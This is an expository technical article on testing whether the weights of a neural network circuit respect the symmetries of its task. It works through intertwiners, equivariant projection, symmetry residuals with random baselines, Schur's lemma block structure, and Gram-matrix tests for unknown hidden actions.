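# Testing whether a neural network circuit's weights respect the symmetries of its task

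## Symmetries, representations and what they demand of a weight matrix

A weight symmetry check tests a claim that a particular part of a neural network carries out a particular computation. Suppose the computation has a symmetry, meaning that a certain change to the inputs changes the answer in a predictable way. Then representation theory, the branch of mathematics that represents symmetries as matrices, predicts a pattern in the network's weights. The pattern is a set of linear equations, so anyone with the weights can test it by multiplying matrices, without running the network. The prediction holds only under certain conditions, and most of the hard questions are about those conditions, but a 2×2 matrix is enough to show the basic idea.

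A neural network takes a list of numbers and alternates between multiplying it by a matrix of weights learned in training and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of the intermediate lists are the neurons of the hidden layers. Language models also have attention heads, which use weight matrices to move information from one position in a text to another.

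### From an algorithm to a claim about weights

Claims of this kind come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. The usual unit of explanation is the circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its edges are the flow of information between them. In what follows, a circuit is a subset of a network's neurons or attention heads, with the weights between them, that someone claims carries out a stated computation.

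Such a claim has two parts, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the "what", a high-level algorithm that tracks the model's internal computation, and the "where", the place of that algorithm in the network. Researchers often test both at once by checking behaviour. Barez and colleagues explain that when researchers look for the circuit behind a capability, they count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen dataset.

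That is a fairly weak test of the "what", because many different algorithms give the same answers on the same dataset. But a claim about the algorithm also has implications for the weights. Training doesn't change the nonlinearity, so whatever a network has learned is in its weights. If a circuit adds two numbers by turning a dial first by $x$ and then by $y$, the weights that multiply $x$ must space the possible values of $x$ evenly around a dial, and we can inspect the weights to check whether they do.

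### Groups and the matrices that stand for them

A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the requirements: composition is associative, one element does nothing, and every element has an inverse. Its example is the equilateral triangle, which has three rotations (counting the rotation by zero degrees) and three reflections. Applying any two of these in succession has the same effect as applying one of the six.

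Two smaller groups are enough for now. The first has two elements, "do nothing" and "swap", and swapping twice does nothing. The second has three elements, the rotations of a ring of three positions by zero, one or two places.

A group acts on a set when each of its elements moves the members of the set around, consistently with composition. The swap acts on pairs of numbers by turning $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, x_1)$. Where the objects are lists of numbers and the moves are linear, each group element becomes a matrix. A rule $\rho$ that assigns an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$, so that composing elements corresponds to multiplying matrices, is a representation. For the swap and for the one-place rotation the matrices are

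$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and indeed $P^2$ and $S^3$ are identity matrices.

A group has many representations. The swap can also act on a single number, either by leaving it alone (the trivial representation) or by flipping its sign, since two sign flips cancel just as two swaps do. $P$ contains both of these representations. Every pair is the sum of a part with equal entries and a part with opposite entries, for example $(5,1) = (3,3) + (2,-2)$. $P$ leaves the first part alone and flips the sign of the second.

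These pieces are irreducible representations, or irreps: representations that leave no smaller subspace fixed as a whole. Every representation of a finite group comes apart into irreps. For the ring of three positions, the triples with equal entries form a line on which $S$ does nothing, and the triples that sum to zero form a plane that $S$ turns by 120 degrees. No line in the plane survives such a turn, so the plane is a single two-dimensional irrep. (That is over the real numbers, where weights live. Over the complex numbers the plane splits again.)

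### What a symmetry requires of a matrix

A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly, $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$, and invariant if the output does not change. *What is an equivariant neural network?* (Lim and Nelson, 2022) illustrates both with the centre of mass of several equal masses. Changing the coordinate system changes the coordinates of the centre in the same way as those of the masses, so the centre is equivariant to that change. It is also invariant to relabelling the masses, which leaves it where it was.

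Equivariant functions can be as nonlinear as one likes. If the function is multiplication by a matrix $W$, however, the definition becomes an equation between matrices:

$$W \rho_{\text{in}}(g) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\, W \quad \text{for every } g.$$

A matrix that satisfies the equivariance condition is called an intertwiner. The two representations may differ, since the input and output can have different sizes and transform in different ways.

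For the swap, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let $W$ take pairs to pairs, and let the swap act by $P$ on both sides. Multiplying by $P$ on the right exchanges the columns of $W$, and multiplying on the left exchanges its rows:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WP = \begin{pmatrix} b & a \\ d & c \end{pmatrix}, \qquad PW = \begin{pmatrix} c & d \\ a & b \end{pmatrix}.$$

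The two products agree exactly when $b = c$ and $a = d$, so the intertwiners are the matrices of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

Swap symmetry reduces the matrix's four free numbers to two. The matrix with rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ satisfies this constraint, but the one with rows $(3,1)$ and $(2,3)$ violates it. The second matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(3,2)$, so swapping the input coordinates should swap the output coordinates and give $(2,3)$, but the matrix sends $(0,1)$ to $(1,3)$.

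The constraint is even simpler in terms of irreps. An intertwiner multiplies every pair with equal entries by $a+b$ and every pair with opposite entries by $a-b$, and it never mixes the two kinds. For the ring of three positions, the same calculation leaves three of the nine entries free, and each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted cyclically by one place. On the irreps, one number scales the line and two others scale and rotate the plane, and the matrix never mixes the line with the plane.

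Trained weights never satisfy such equations to the last decimal, so in practice one measures how far a matrix is from the nearest intertwiner.

### The symmetry of the task

The analyst first writes down the symmetry of the task. Addition modulo $n$ is addition on a clock face with $n$ hours, so on a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Moving the first input forward by one hour moves the answer forward by one as well, since 10 plus 5 is 3. More generally, if the first input moves by $j$ and the second by $k$, the answer moves by $j+k$, so the answer stays the same when one input moves forward by as much as the other moves back.

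Networks usually receive such inputs as one-hot vectors, lists of $n$ numbers that are all zero except for a 1 at the position of the input. Shifting an input by one hour multiplies its vector by the $n \times n$ version of $S$. So the input representation applies $S^j$ to the vector for $x$ and $S^k$ to the vector for $y$, and the output representation applies $S^{j+k}$ to the list of scores for the $n$ possible answers. These representations follow from the definition of addition, so we can work them out without examining a network.

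A single matrix from inputs to scores can satisfy the resulting equations only if it gives every answer the same score, so it cannot identify the correct one. Let $A$ be the block of that matrix that multiplies the vector for $x$. Equivariance requires $A S^j = S^{j+k} A$ for all $j$ and $k$. Setting $j = 0$ gives $A = S^k A$, so every column of $A$ is constant. Setting $k = -j$ gives $A S^j = A$, so every row is constant too. All entries of $A$ are then equal, and the same argument applies to the block for $y$. To add correctly, a network that respects the symmetry therefore needs at least one hidden layer with a nonlinearity. This creates a difficulty, because the definition of addition does not determine how a shift acts on hidden neurons.

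### The hidden action

The hidden action is the representation by which a symmetry acts on a hidden layer. A very small network shows what it looks like. Two hidden ReLU neurons compute the distance between two numbers: one takes $x_1 - x_2$, the other takes $x_2 - x_1$, and the output is their sum. The weight matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

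On the input $(5,2)$ the neurons have activations 3 and 0, and on $(2,5)$ they have activations 0 and 3. Swapping the inputs swaps the activations, so the hidden action is $P$, and both layers satisfy their symmetry conditions, $W_1 P = P W_1$ and $W_2 P = W_2$.

If an analyst assumed that the swap leaves each hidden neuron unchanged, the first equation would be $W_1 P = W_1$, but the actual weights satisfy $W_1 P = -W_1$. A flawless network would therefore fail the test badly because the analyst's assumption was wrong. The same assumption would be right for a network whose two hidden neurons compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Both networks have the same inputs, the same group and an invariant output, but the swap acts differently on their hidden neurons.

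In Lim and Nelson's definition of an equivariant network, each layer has its own representation, and the network's designer chooses all of them. When a network has learned its task by ordinary training, the analyst has to find or derive the representations. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that, under an assumption about how far a network's function determines its weights, a network with an equivariant function can be given weights that compute the same function and make every layer equivariant with respect to some actions on the hidden layers. The analyst still has to work out which actions these are, but the nonlinearity limits the options. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) shows that, with ReLU, a hidden action can only reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors.

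### Reordering neurons

Neural networks have another kind of symmetry, which is easy to confuse with the ones above. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes a hidden layer's contribution to the output as a sum with one term per neuron,

$$\sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and the offset going into neuron $j$, and $a_j$ holds the weights coming out. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. One can therefore renumber the neurons, moving all their weights along with them, and get different weight matrices that compute the same function.

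This works for every network of this form, including an untrained one with random weights, so it carries no information about the task. For example, the two neurons of a first layer with rows $(2,5)$ and $(-1,3)$ can always be exchanged, but exchanging the inputs as well changes the rows to $(3,-1)$ and $(5,2)$, which is a different matrix. In the distance network, exchanging both leaves the matrix unchanged, so $W_1 = P W_1 P$. A weight symmetry check looks for this match between a reordering of the neurons and a transformation of the inputs.

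Reordering complicates the search for the hidden action. Two training runs can arrive at the same solution with the neurons in different orders, and then the hidden action is a different matrix in each. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. Attention heads allow even more freedom. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible matrix can go between a head's query and key weights, which determine the positions the head attends to, provided its inverse goes in as well. A sensible check has to produce the same result for all these equivalent versions of a network.

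### Doing without forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. The obvious way to test for a symmetry is to run many forward passes, on chosen inputs and on transformed versions of them, and check whether the outputs transform as they should. For addition modulo 100, one can test all 10,000 pairs of inputs. For photographs or English sentences, one has to choose a sample, and the result describes the network only on that sample. *Weight Oracles* (2026) makes this criticism of activation-based interpretability in general, and adds that such methods cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless someone knows which inputs to try.

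The choice of inputs can affect which circuit a search finds. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind a plain copying task in five language models from the Pythia family, varying only how common the words to be copied were in the training data. Their search method relies on activation patching, which runs the model on an original prompt and a corrupted one, then repeats one of the runs with a single component's activity swapped in from the other. The 75 circuits they extracted differed in structure between frequency bands, with larger circuits for rarer words. These differences seem to have been an artefact of the search, because in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

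The equation $W \rho_{\text{in}}(g) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\, W$ contains no input $x$, so checking it covers every input the layer could receive, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of test cases. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from weights alone to reading a program instead of watching it run. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (Veefkind and Cesa, 2024) introduces image networks with extra parameters that record how strictly each layer obeys a symmetry, which an analyst can read without a forward pass. An ordinary network has no such parameters, so the analyst has to compute this from $W$.

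A weight matrix shows which connections exist, but finding out which of them the network uses takes real inputs. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) splits the influence of one internal feature of a language model on a later one into two factors, the first feature's activity, which varies with the input, and a connection strength, which depends only on weights. The connection strengths alone were enough to describe features that respond to particular words whatever the context. For features that depend on context, they could mislead, so the method keeps only the words that activate the feature in a forward pass. An analyst who checks weights also still has to decide where the circuit ends, which group to test and what the hidden action is.

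## How the check is computed from the weights

Once an analyst has settled all three questions and has a weight matrix $W$ with known representations $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ on its two sides, the rest is arithmetic. The analyst tests the intertwiner equation on a few group elements, computes the intertwiner nearest to $W$, and reports how much of $W$ remains after subtracting that intertwiner.

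A small example is enough to follow every step. Take the ring of three positions, with the one-place rotation $S$ acting on both sides, and the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the 5 were a 2, each row would be the row above it shifted by one place, and $W$ would be an intertwiner.

### Testing the generators

The equation $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)W$ has to hold for every $g$, but we don't have to test every $g$. If it holds for $g$ and for $h$, it holds for their composition:

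$$W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)\rho_{\text{in}}(h) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)W\rho_{\text{in}}(h) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\rho_{\text{out}}(h)W.$$

If the equation holds for $g$, multiplying it by $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)^{-1}$ on the left and $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^{-1}$ on the right shows that it also holds for the inverse of $g$. So it is enough to test a set of generators, which are elements that can be composed and inverted to build all the others.

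*A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups* (Finzi, Welling and Wilson, 2021) uses this fact to design equivariant layers. Even very large groups can have few generators. A ring of any size needs one. The permutations of $n$ objects need two, although there are $n!$ of them. The Rubik's Cube group has more than $4 \times 10^{19}$ elements but can be generated by six, one for each face.

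For the example there is one equation to test:

$$WS = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad SW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 5 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The products differ in two entries, by 3 each, so $W$ is not an intertwiner. The difference $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g) - \rho_{\text{out}}(g)W$ is the commutation error at $g$. When the representations are orthogonal, meaning that their matrices preserve lengths, the size of the error at a composition $gh$ is at most the sum of the sizes at $g$ and at $h$. If the errors on the generators are small, they therefore stay small on elements composed of a few generators, but they can add up on elements that require many.

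Continuous groups, such as the rotations of a circle, have infinitely many elements, and no finite set generates them all. They do have infinitesimal generators, matrices that describe the start of a motion. For rotations about the vertical axis in three dimensions, the infinitesimal generator is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the rotation by an angle $t$ is the matrix exponential $e^{tA} = I + tA + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2A^2 + \dots$ Write $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ for the forms that a generator takes in the two representations. Differentiating $We^{tA_{\text{in}}} = e^{tA_{\text{out}}}W$ at $t = 0$ gives

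$$W A_{\text{in}} = A_{\text{out}} W.$$

Conversely, if this equation holds, $W$ can also be moved past every power of the generators, and therefore past the whole exponential series. Finzi and colleagues prove that it is enough to check one such equation per dimension of the group and one ordinary equation for each discrete generator, such as a reflection. The group of rotations in three-dimensional space therefore requires three equations.

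### The nearest intertwiner

A failed equation doesn't tell us by how much $W$ fails. For that we need the equivariant projection, the average

$$P(W) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \rho_{\text{out}}(g)^{-1}\, W\, \rho_{\text{in}}(g),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of group elements. (For a continuous group an integral replaces the sum.) The average is always an intertwiner, because transforming it by another group element only changes the order of the terms. If $W$ is already an intertwiner, every term equals $W$ and the average leaves it alone.

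Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, study this averaging operator for functions in general, with linear maps as a special case. They show that it splits any map into an equivariant part and a part that averages to zero, and that the two are orthogonal. For orthogonal representations and the usual norm on matrices (the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries), $P(W)$ is therefore the intertwiner closest to $W$, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

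$$\|W\|^2 = \|P(W)\|^2 + \|W - P(W)\|^2.$$

The symmetry residual is the share of the total that belongs to the second term:

$$r(W) = \frac{\|W - P(W)\|^2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

The ratio is 0 for an intertwiner and 1 for a matrix with no equivariant part. Dividing by $\|W\|^2$ makes it independent of the scale of the weights. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) normalise their measure in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* for a similar reason, since a raw equivariance error grows with the size of the output and is hard to interpret.

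For the ring, the average replaces each entry by the mean of its cyclic diagonal. The main diagonal 2, 2, 5 becomes 3, 3, 3, and the other two diagonals are constant already:

$$P(W) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W - P(W) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared norm of the leftover is $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ and that of $W$ is 36, so the residual is $6/36$, or about 17%.

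Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, prove that, for orthogonal representations, the largest commutation error over the group lies between the norm of the residual, $\|W - P(W)\|$, and twice that norm. The lower bound holds because the residual is an average of commutation errors, each multiplied by a matrix that preserves lengths. The upper bound holds because $P(W)$ commutes exactly, so the commutation error is the difference of two terms that each have the same norm as the residual. In the example, the residual has norm $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ and the commutation error has norm $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$.

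Averaging needs every group element and takes two matrix multiplications for each. Finzi and colleagues avoid this by treating the entries of $W$ as one long vector and stacking the equations for all the generators into a single matrix $C$. The vectors that $C$ sends to zero are the intertwiners. The singular value decomposition of $C$ gives an orthonormal basis for them, and if the columns of $Q$ are that basis, multiplying the vector of $W$'s entries by $QQ^\top$ projects it onto the intertwiners. They find this too slow when $W$ has more than about 5,000 entries, so they then search for the basis by gradient descent.

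When the whole model is linear, the leftover corresponds to extra prediction error. Suppose the true answers are an equivariant linear function of the input plus noise, and the input distribution is symmetric. Elesedy and Zaidi show that replacing $W$ by $P(W)$ then lowers the expected squared error on new data by exactly the average of $\|(W - P(W))x\|^2$ over the inputs $x$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, this average is $\|W - P(W)\|^2$, so in the example projecting would lower the expected squared error by 6.

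In a deep network the effect is less predictable. Berndt and Stühmer took three networks that remove the streaks metal implants cause in CT scans, and replaced their trained linear layers with projections for quarter-turn rotations. Image quality fell from 42.1 to 23.6 decibels in one network, rose from 41.4 to 41.6 in another, and fell from 42.4 to 41.4 in the third. The first network may have relied on asymmetric weights, or it may have had the symmetry under a different arrangement of channels, which the projection destroyed. The projection assumed a particular hidden action, in which a quarter turn rotates each filter and shifts the channels in groups of four, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to arrange the channels that way.

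### What a random matrix scores

A residual of 17% is hard to judge without knowing what a matrix with no symmetry would score. The natural comparison is a random matrix whose entries are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Such a matrix has no preferred direction in the space of all matrices of its shape, so on average each dimension holds an equal share of its squared norm. If $W$ has $mn$ entries and the intertwiners fill $k$ dimensions, the expected residual is

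$$1 - \frac{k}{mn}.$$

For the ring, $k = 3$ and $mn = 9$, so the baseline is about 67%. The example is well below that, but a random matrix with only nine entries can also score low by chance, and about one in a hundred would score 17% or less. For large matrices, the residual barely varies between random draws.

The number $k$ is the average over the group of $\operatorname{tr}\rho_{\text{in}}(g) \cdot \operatorname{tr}\rho_{\text{out}}(g)$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, so computing it doesn't require solving any equations. The three rotations of the ring have traces 3, 0 and 0, which gives $k = (9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3$.

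Even so, a residual far below the baseline can be misleading, because a large constant in the weights can hide a broken symmetry. Adding 10 to every entry of the example raises $\|W\|^2$ from 36 to 1,176 but leaves the leftover unchanged, since a matrix with equal entries is an intertwiner for any action that permutes coordinates. The residual therefore falls from 17% to 0.5%.

Scaling neurons can have the opposite effect. In the distance network from the previous section, double the weights going into the first hidden neuron and halve the weight coming out. With ReLU, the network still computes the same function, but its first weight matrix now has rows $(2,-2)$ and $(-1,1)$, and its residual under the swap is 10%. The network is still symmetric, but its hidden action now rescales the neurons as well as exchanging them, so the action isn't orthogonal. Elesedy and Zaidi point to a standard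 fix, the Weyl trick, which replaces the usual inner product with its average over the group. For hidden actions that reorder and rescale neurons, this amounts to rescaling each neuron so that the action only reorders them. It therefore makes sense to put the neurons on a common scale before computing a residual.

### Schur's lemma and the block pattern

A single number also doesn't show which parts of a matrix break the symmetry. To find them, we write the matrix in coordinates adapted to the irreps, where Schur's lemma determines the form of every intertwiner. An intertwiner between two irreps that are not equivalent (the same up to a change of coordinates) is zero, and an intertwiner from an irrep to itself is, over the complex numbers, a multiple of the identity.

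Real weights allow slightly more freedom in the second part. As Veefkind and Cesa note, the intertwiners from a real irrep to itself can fill one, two or four dimensions, depending on the irrep. The plane that $S$ turns by 120 degrees has the two found earlier, for scaling and rotating, and its intertwiners have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} \alpha & \beta \\ -\beta & \alpha \end{pmatrix}.$$

A general representation splits into isotypic blocks, each containing all copies of one irrep. For equivariance, every entry of $W$ that connects blocks of different irreps must be zero. Within the block for an irrep that occurs $a$ times in the input and $b$ times in the output, the matrix must be a $b \times a$ grid of small intertwiners. For rotations, Berndt and Stühmer use this structure to compute the projection without an integral, by setting the forbidden entries to zero and averaging inside each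 remaining block.

For the ring, take one coordinate along $(1,1,1)$ and two in the plane of triples that sum to zero, along $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,-2)$, with all three directions scaled to length 1. The example becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & -1.41 \\ 0 & 1.5 & 0.87 \\ -1.41 & -0.87 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Schur's lemma requires the first row and column to be zero apart from the 4, and the diagonal entries of the lower-right block to be equal. The two entries of $-1.41$ mix the line with the plane, which breaks the first requirement and accounts for 4 of the 6 units of leftover. The gap between 1.5 and 3.5 accounts for the other 2. The projection deletes the mixing entries and replaces 1.5 and 3.5 with their mean, 2.5. Adding 10 to every entry of $W$ would change only the 4, to 34, so computing a residual for each block shows the failure that the single residual hid.

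The blocks also show a limit of the test. In three dimensions, $S$ is a 120-degree rotation about the direction $(1,1,1)$, and its intertwiners commute with every rotation about that direction. A single linear layer that passes the test for the ring of three therefore also passes for this infinite group of rotations, so passing does not show which of the two groups the task has.

For continuous groups, the check can also measure how strongly the weights break the symmetry. Rahman and colleagues write the condition $WA_{\text{in}} = A_{\text{out}}W$ as one large matrix acting on the entries of $W$ and compute its singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions. Directions with value 0 are intertwiners, and directions with small values break the symmetry only slightly. For rotations about $(1,1,1)$, the value is 0 in three of the nine dimensions, 1 in the four that mix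 the line with the plane, and 2 in the two that distort the plane. Under a small rotation, a distortion of the plane therefore breaks the symmetry twice as much as a mixing error of the same size.

### A lookup table over $S_5$

The constraints become severe for larger groups. $S_5$ is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. A table that scores each possible answer $z$ for each permutation $x$ is a $120 \times 120$ matrix with 14,400 entries.

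Suppose first that the score stays the same when we multiply both $x$ and $z$ on the left by the same permutation $g$. Choosing $g = x^{-1}$ shows that the score depends only on $x^{-1}z$, which leaves 120 free numbers. The table for "multiply $x$ by a fixed permutation on the right" has this symmetry.

Suppose the score must also stay the same when $x$ and $z$ are both multiplied on the right by any $h$. This multiplication turns $x^{-1}z$ into $h^{-1}(x^{-1}z)h$, which is the same permutation with the five objects relabelled. Relabelling preserves only the permutation's cycle lengths, so the score can depend only on those. The cycle lengths add up to 5, and there are 7 ways to write 5 as a sum of positive integers, ignoring order. Two-sided symmetry therefore reduces the 14,400 free numbers to 7.

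Counting by irreps gives the same totals. $S_5$ has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and an irrep of dimension $d$ occurs $d$ times in the 120-dimensional space of one-hot vectors. One-sided symmetry leaves $d^2$ free numbers for each irrep, 120 in total, while two-sided symmetry leaves one for each irrep, seven in total.

A random table would have an expected residual of 99.2% under one-sided symmetry and 99.95% under two-sided symmetry, with hardly any variation. A trained table with a residual of even 50% would therefore be very far from chance. The check takes little compute despite the size of the matrix, because the representations only reorder entries. For one-sided symmetry, averaging over the group takes about 1.7 million additions. The test doesn't constrain the seven numbers, so passing it doesn't show which irreps a network uses.

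Full symmetry under reordering is still more restrictive. If all permutations of $n$ coordinates act on both sides, Finzi and colleagues find that the space of intertwiners has only two dimensions for any $n$, because each matrix has one value on the diagonal and one everywhere else. Lim and Nelson give the extreme case of all rotations of $n$-dimensional space. When $n$ is 3 or more, the only intertwiners are multiples of the identity, which are too few to make a useful layer.

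### When the hidden action is unknown

The test so far requires knowing how the symmetry acts on both the inputs and outputs of $W$. For a network's first layer, the task usually determines the action on the inputs, $\rho_{\text{in}}$, but not the action on the hidden neurons. Another version of the test doesn't need the hidden action and uses the Gram matrix $W^\top W$ instead. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of this matrix is the dot product of columns $i$ and $j$ of $W$, where column $i$ contains the weights from input $i$ to all the hidden neurons. Reordering the neurons doesn't change these dot products.

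When $\rho_{\text{in}}$ is orthogonal, the Gram matrix commutes with every $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$ if and only if some orthogonal hidden action makes $W$ equivariant. This action is defined on the image of $W$, the set of all vectors $Wx$.

One direction is a single line. If $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g) = \rho_{\text{h}}(g)W$ with $\rho_{\text{h}}(g)$ orthogonal, then

$$\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^\top W^\top W \rho_{\text{in}}(g) = W^\top \rho_{\text{h}}(g)^\top \rho_{\text{h}}(g) W = W^\top W,$$

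and multiplying by $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$ on the left gives the commutation.

For the converse, suppose the Gram matrix commutes with $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$. Then $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x$ has the same length as $Wx$ for every $x$, since

$$\|W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x\|^2 = x^\top \rho_{\text{in}}(g)^\top W^\top W \rho_{\text{in}}(g)\, x = x^\top W^\top W x = \|Wx\|^2.$$

The hidden action sends $Wx$ to $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x$. This doesn't depend on the choice of $x$, because if $Wx = Wy$, then $W(x-y)$ has length zero, so $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)(x-y)$ does too. The action is linear, preserves lengths and respects composition, so it is an orthogonal representation. It equals $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)W^{+}$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, which sends each vector in the image of $W$ to one of its preimages.

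For inputs on a ring, the test checks whether the dot product of two columns depends only on the distance between their inputs. The running example fails because its columns have squared lengths 5, 5 and 26, and these would have to be equal.

This version asks for less than equivariance of the network, because it accepts any orthogonal hidden action, whereas a layer of ReLU neurons can only have one that reorders and rescales them. Consider two hidden neurons whose weights place the three positions of a ring at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

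$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $-\tfrac12$ elsewhere, so it passes the check. The symmetry acts on the hidden space by rotating the triangle by 120 degrees, which reordering the two neurons cannot do. After ReLU, the three positions have activations $(1,0)$, $(0,0.87)$ and $(0,0)$, which no longer have the symmetry.

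A wide layer can also pass the test by chance. The columns of a random matrix with many rows have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal, so their Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, which commutes with every matrix of the same size. With three inputs and 1,000 random neurons, the residual of the Gram matrix is about 0.3%. The baseline should therefore come from Gram matrices of random weights with the same shape, because the 67% for a random $3 \times 3$ matrix would be far too high.

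For a layer from hidden neurons to outputs, the analyst can test in the same way whether $WW^\top$ commutes with $\rho_{\text{out}}$. If both layers pass separately, they may still need different hidden actions, so it is safer to compute the action from the first layer and test the second layer against that action.

### From weight error to output error

The network's output is usually what matters most. The averaging operator also works on whole functions, replacing $f(x)$ with the average of $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)^{-1}f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x)$ over $g$. *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* (2026) defines the equivariance defect of a trained network as its difference from this average, and *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) computes a similar error for each irrep separately. Both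 quantities are zero exactly when the function is equivariant. Evaluating them for a nonlinear network requires forward passes on transformed inputs, but we can compute an upper bound from the weights alone.

Take a two-layer network $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$. Assume that all the representations are orthogonal and that the nonlinearity commutes with the hidden action, $\sigma(\rho_{\text{h}}(g)v) = \rho_{\text{h}}(g)\sigma(v)$. Assume also that $\sigma(0) = 0$ and that $\sigma$ never increases the distance between two vectors by more than a factor $L$. For ReLU, $L = 1$. Name the commutation errors of the two layers

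$$E_1 = W_1\rho_{\text{in}}(g) - \rho_{\text{h}}(g)W_1, \qquad E_2 = W_2\rho_{\text{h}}(g) - \rho_{\text{out}}(g)W_2.$$

Now subtract and add the term $W_2\,\sigma(\rho_{\text{h}}(g)W_1x)$ in the output error. Because $\sigma$ commutes with the hidden action, the result is

$$f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x) - \rho_{\text{out}}(g)f(x) = W_2\big[\sigma(W_1\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x) - \sigma(\rho_{\text{h}}(g)W_1x)\big] + E_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

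The two vectors inside the square brackets have arguments that differ by $E_1x$, so they are at most $L\|E_1\|\|x\|$ apart. The vector $\sigma(W_1x)$ has length at most $L\|W_1\|\|x\|$. Hence

$$\|f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x) - \rho_{\text{out}}(g)f(x)\| \le L\big(\|W_2\|\|E_1\| + \|W_1\|\|E_2\|\big)\|x\|,$$

where the norm of a matrix is now the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. This is never more than the Frobenius norm, so twice the norm of each layer's leftover can stand in for its commutation error.

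If the hidden layer has offsets, the hidden action must leave them unchanged as well, so neurons that it exchanges need equal offsets. Lim and Nelson show how a single unequal offset breaks the symmetry of a layer that otherwise commutes with permutations.

If one weight in the distance network is increased by a tenth, so that the first neuron computes $1.1x_1 - x_2$, the residual of the first layer is 0.12%. The network now returns 3.5 on the input $(5,2)$ but still returns 3 on $(2,5)$. This output error of 0.5 is within the bound of 0.76. The error is large relative to the residual because the residual is a share of squared norm, and output errors scale with the square root of the residual. For example, a residual of 1% corresponds to a leftover with a tenth of the matrix's norm.

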